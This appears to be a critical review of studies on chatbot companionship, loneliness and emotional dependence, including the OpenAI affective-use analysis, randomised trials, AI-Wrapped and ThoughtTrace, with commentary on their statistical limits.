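The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Wellbeing on ChatGPT* (2025), by Jason Phang of OpenAI and nine co-authors, including Fang, examines how people use the service when nobody has given them a task. It pairs the trial with an analysis of ChatGPT's own records that outsiders could hardly repeat, with particular attention to voice mode. Fortune put the analysis at nearly 40 million interactions, while the paper's abstract says it covered more than three million conversations, each of which can contain many exchanges. The team also surveyed more than 4,000 users.

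To protect users' privacy, Phang and colleagues used an LLM to classify the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them. Each classifier answered a yes-or-no question about a conversation or part of one. Broad classifiers covered themes such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence, while narrower ones detected specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers could then count how often each sign appeared.

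They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional signs, and that most people's conversations contained few of them. Very high use was also associated with more self-reported dependence, as in the trial.

If, say, one ChatGPT user in a hundred relied on it heavily for emotional support, a sample of 981 would include about ten such people, or roughly one per condition. A chatbot could help or harm those ten people a great deal without detectably changing their groups' averages. The October result is therefore compatible with serious effects on a minority, and the usage study gives some idea of how small that minority might be.

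The classifiers detect what people write or say, so a lonely person who asks only for recipes won't trigger them. A user with hundreds of conversations also has more chances to trigger them than a user with three. Because nobody assigned these people to heavy or light use, the survey can't show whether ChatGPT made its heaviest users dependent or attracted people who were already inclined to become dependent.

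### Trials with a comparison group

Other researchers have since run trials with the kind of control group the Media Lab study lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives, but again the researchers hadn't assigned this perception, which participants brought to the study or developed during it.

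This agrees with the October version, but the trial was much smaller. With about 92 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the smallest difference the Media Lab team could detect between two modes. The trial makes a large effect on the average person over three weeks less likely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

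UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a later experiment in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. The chatbot did no better than the journal, even though its designers had based it on principles from relationship science, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

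The journal group let the researchers compare the chatbot with writing alone as well as with a human. The human was better than the chatbot, and the chatbot added nothing detectable to a minute or so of writing. New students may be a special case, since many are looking for friends and a stranger from the same year might become one. Texting a stranger could work out differently for an older person with a settled circle of friends, or for someone who can't easily leave the house.

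None of these experiments randomised how much people used a chatbot, so the link that survived the October revision still needs explaining. Following people for longer can help show which change comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on connection.

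Both could be true, since a person might turn to a chatbot because they have few friends and then feel more isolated after a few months of using it, without losing any friends. But the answer shouldn't depend so much on which questionnaire the researchers choose. The study was also observational, so a bereavement or a move to a new city could have increased both chatbot use and loneliness. Still, the study makes it harder to attribute the heavy users' worse scores in Fang's trial only to ChatGPT or only to loneliness that predated the trial.

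## Public statements and studies of everyday chatbot use, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, three months after the first version of the chatbot trial appeared, Fang spoke at a webinar on whether governments should regulate people's relationships with AI, hosted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The programme, in ITIF's *Should Policymakers Regulate Human-AI Relationships?* (2025), included questions about whether AI companions should have to keep healthy boundaries with vulnerable people and what standards should apply to companions used for mental health.

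Lowey (2025) reports in *AI chatbots being used as friends, confidants and therapists are causing harm* that the other three panellists had clear views on the law. Clyde Vanel, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had drafted a bill that would make developers liable for harm their companion chatbots cause to minors. It would also require obvious warnings that the user is not talking to a human. Melodi Dinçer, a lawyer at the Tech Justice Law Project, called such warnings "extremely easy to ignore" and wanted rules on how companies design chatbots. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, worried that lawmakers would over-regulate private conversations and deprive people of the benefits of AI.

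Fang mostly talked about research. She said people were using ChatGPT for "very personal and emotional conversations", and summarised the trial's findings on longer daily use. She also compared AI to a mirror of society's values, saying that if people value convenience and "de-prioritize the relationships that we have with people", they will get more technology that helps them do so.

The comparison leaves out the companies, which decide how warm or flattering a chatbot is. Dinçer told the same panel that companies had released these products without first involving the public. People who accept Fang's remark could still disagree about whether the law or families and communities should protect human relationships. Lowey does not report Fang supporting or opposing any law, and neither does Route Fifty's *‘More research needed’ on regulating human and AI relationships*, which quotes only the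 other three panellists.

Fang also tried to explain why, in the March version of the trial, the neutral voice had seemed to do more harm than the engaging one and personal conversations had seemed to create less dependence than open-ended ones. According to Lowey, she speculated that participants may already have been lonelier or less sociable than most people when they enrolled. Every condition should have had a similar share of such people, so this would explain the results only if they react unusually to certain voices or topics. Given the October revision, the differences themselves may not be real.

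### Interviews about the trial

Few of Fang's own statements about chatbots are in print, and most come from interviews in the months after the trial's release. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), published two weeks before the webinar, she asked whether loneliness leads to heavier chatbot use or the reverse. She suggested that later studies could recruit people who are already severely lonely or depressed and include a group that doesn't use AI.

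She also distinguished chatbots from games and social media, where users still interact with other people. With a chatbot, she said, "You're in your own little bubble." The contrast is fair for group chats and multiplayer games but weaker for someone who silently scrolls through strangers' videos. A person might also well use ChatGPT to ask how to make up with a friend.

Fang was more careful about cause and effect than some headline writers. She told CBS News, as quoted by MIT News, that extended use "is correlated with more negative outcomes", and that how people treat the chatbot matters as much as how it treats them. The MIT Media Lab introduced her interview with the radio programme Marketplace under the title *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness*, which implies that the chatbot causes the harm. In the summary below the title, Fang describes the answer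 as complicated so far.

### AI-Wrapped: a year of conversations

People in the trial used ChatGPT because researchers had asked them to, but Fang later studied conversations people had started for their own reasons. Companies hold most records of such conversations, and public collections seldom cover the same person for long. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at CHI 2026, describes a website that gives people a playful report on their year with AI in exchange for their records. The report is modelled on Spotify's annual listening summaries, and the researchers keep the analysis.

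A participant exports their history from ChatGPT or Anthropic's chatbot Claude and uploads it. They can look through it and delete anything they don't want to share. Software replaces email addresses, phone numbers and the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. It keeps only the messages the participant wrote in 2025, removes code, drops messages of fewer than ten characters and cuts long ones off at 400 characters.

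The remaining text goes to a GPT-5 model, under an agreement that OpenAI will not retain it. The model lists the person's five main topics, three "red flags" (uses of AI that might cause them trouble later) and three "green flags" (healthy uses). It also describes how the person treats the chatbot. If a history is too long to process at once, the model profiles one stretch at a time, then merges the profiles.

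To compare participants, the team groups similar items from all the reports. One model converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups items with similar numbers. GPT-4o then sorts these small groups into five to ten broad categories and names them. Fang and colleagues based this procedure on Clio, Anthropic's method for finding trends in conversations while exposing as little of their content as possible.

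Between 23 December 2025 and 1 February 2026, 82 adults in the United States completed the process and contributed 48,495 conversations, an average of 591 each over the year, or more than one and a half a day. Two-thirds of participants had at least one topic in a category about design, storytelling and editing, and three-quarters had one in a category about existential and emotional themes.

The second category, exploring the meaning of life, is broad enough that it could include a programmer's complaint about a bug. It contains 13 topics that GPT-4o grouped under debugging software and "Coping with Coding-Induced Existential Crises", and 16 about combinations of art and technology.

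### Why 73% is not a rate of over-reliance

The model flagged 60 participants (73.2% of the sample) for over-relying on AI to manage their emotional and professional lives. It gave every participant three red flags, for a total of 246. The team could sort 237 of these into categories, and 77 of them (32.5%) were for over-reliance.

The instructions called for three red flags, so even someone who had used ChatGPT sensibly all year would have received three. With three flags per person, a category with less than a third of the flags can easily include most of the people.

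Suppose the model had handed out flags at random, each with a 77 in 246 chance (about 31%) of concerning over-reliance. The probability of a person getting none in three would be 0.687 × 0.687 × 0.687, or about 0.32. About 68% of people would then have at least one, which is close to the reported figure. The percentage would also change if the researchers simply asked for a different number of flags:

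| Red flags per person | People with at least one over-reliance flag, if assigned at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 85% |

The instructions also encouraged exaggeration. Fang and colleagues told the model to be "witty, slightly ruthless, and deeply observant", in the style of a comedian with a therapy licence. They chose a setting that makes the output more varied, so the same history could produce different flags on another run. These choices suit an entertaining report that people might show friends, but they make it a poor measure of a psychological problem.

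The over-reliance category is mixed. Eleven of its flags concern support at work, and five concern using AI to manipulate other people, which is hardly over-reliance. A narrower group, on using AI as a substitute for emotional support or therapy, covers 20.7% of participants. This group is closer to what most readers would worry about, but it comes from the same process, and the team did not validate the flags against an independent measure of dependence.

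One comparison in the paper gives a reason to doubt its over-reliance flags. Ten of the 16 heaviest users, who had more than 1,000 conversations in the year, received a flag, as did eight of the 11 lightest users, who had fewer than 100. These groups are too small to show that light users rely on AI more, but a good measure of over-reliance should flag people who have three conversations a day more often than people who have fewer than two a week.

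The sample also isn't representative of the population. Fang and colleagues recruited through social media, and participants had to be interested enough to export a year of chats. Of those who gave their details, most were under 35 and had a degree. Ten of the 29 who named their state lived in Massachusetts, where MIT is.

The paper's claims about perfectionism have similar problems. The team found perfectionism-related flags for 71 participants, who averaged 7.1 messages per conversation, compared with 6.4 for the other 11. Fang and colleagues connect this with evidence that AI can intensify work. But the median, which a few very long conversations affect less, was lower for the flagged group (5.0 messages) than for the rest (5.8).

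Fang and colleagues also suggest that heavy users may come to treat AI more like a thinking partner, because 15 of the 16 had a topic in the existential category. This is interesting because heavy users did worse in the trial. But having one such topic out of five doesn't show that a person spends more time on philosophy than on emails, and the paper describes its subgroup comparisons as exploratory.

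Fang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits in the paper, including the self-selected sample and the risk that the "wrapped" format encourages a stylised reading of people's chats. They analysed only the users' messages, so the results don't show whether the chatbot encouraged or discouraged a habit. Each report also summarises a whole year, so it can't show whether someone became more reliant over time. The team proposes using established risk categories and validated classifiers in future versions.

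Their findings about collecting chats are probably more reliable. Participants called the reports "accurate" and said they felt "seen", but some were surprised by how much they had told the chatbot. Even though the team removed names and OpenAI retained nothing, people worried that someone would judge them. This worry is reasonable, because an account of a divorce or a rare illness can be revealing even without a name. The people most embarrassed by their chats are the least likely to upload them, so such a study may miss those whose use is most worrying. Exporting the records was also difficult, and Fang and colleagues describe the process as ranging from "cumbersome to impossible".

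### ThoughtTrace: what users think but don't type

In May 2026, *ThoughtTrace*, by Jin, Li and colleagues, presented a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had also recorded their thoughts, which a chat history alone does not include. Fang is fourth of the nine authors. Chuanyang Jin and Tianmin Shu of Johns Hopkins University conceived the project, and two of the other authors work at Google Research.

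The team recruited participants through Prolific, which connects researchers with volunteers for online studies. Each participant chose two everyday tasks and had up to ten minutes for each, chatting with one of 20 LLMs without knowing which. They added notes next to their own messages on why they had sent them, and next to the replies on what they thought. The chatbot could not see these notes. The published collection covers 1,058 people, 2,155 conversations and 10,174 thoughts, although the paper's listing for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher counts of conversations and thoughts.

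In one example, a user says they are flying to Brazil for a conference and asks what to prepare. They ask because they have little experience of international travel and fear forgetting something important, but they don't say so. The chatbot replies with a standard packing list, which the user finds helpful but too generic, and they notice that it ignores the conference. Without mentioning any of this, they then ask for a three-part checklist covering preparations at home, packing and the arrival in Brazil.

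Jin and colleagues tested whether three leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, could work out such thoughts from the conversation. Another LLM scored each guess from 1 to 5 on how well it matched what the user had written, with 2 meaning minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the person, because people often have several reasons for a question and write down only one, and a human reader might not have done much better.

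When the models had access to the thoughts, they could better predict what the user would type next. This makes sense, since someone who has just noted that a reply is too long will probably ask for a shorter one. The average score for similarity to the real message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100, which is still poor.

The team also used the thoughts to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. They found replies that disappointed users, had an LLM rewrite each one to address the complaint, and trained the model to prefer the new version. For comparison, they did the same using only users' follow-up messages, both from ThoughtTrace and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judges whether a model's answers beat those of a reference model.

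| Source of the rewrites | Win rate, adjusted for writing style |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5% |
| Follow-up messages in WildChat | 41.5% |
| Follow-up messages in ThoughtTrace | 43.6% |
| Recorded thoughts in ThoughtTrace | 48.1% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary messages, and the thoughts added another 4.5 points. Part of this extra gain may come from quantity, because the team found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the thoughts and only 450 in the messages. This hardly matters to a company, since its chat records don't contain the complaints that users keep to themselves. However, users would have to keep writing those complaints down, and few would do that without being paid.

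Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing down a thought can change the conversation, and that people can report only the reasons they are aware of. Most of the tasks were also ordinary, and lifestyle topics such as travel and food were the most common. ThoughtTrace therefore provides little evidence about lonely people who talk to a chatbot every night, although researchers could use the same method to ask them why.

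The results are another reason to be cautious about AI-Wrapped. If leading models often fail to identify why someone sent a message even when they can see the earlier conversation, GPT-5 probably could not reliably tell from the user's messages alone whether a person was replacing a therapist or complaining about a bad day.
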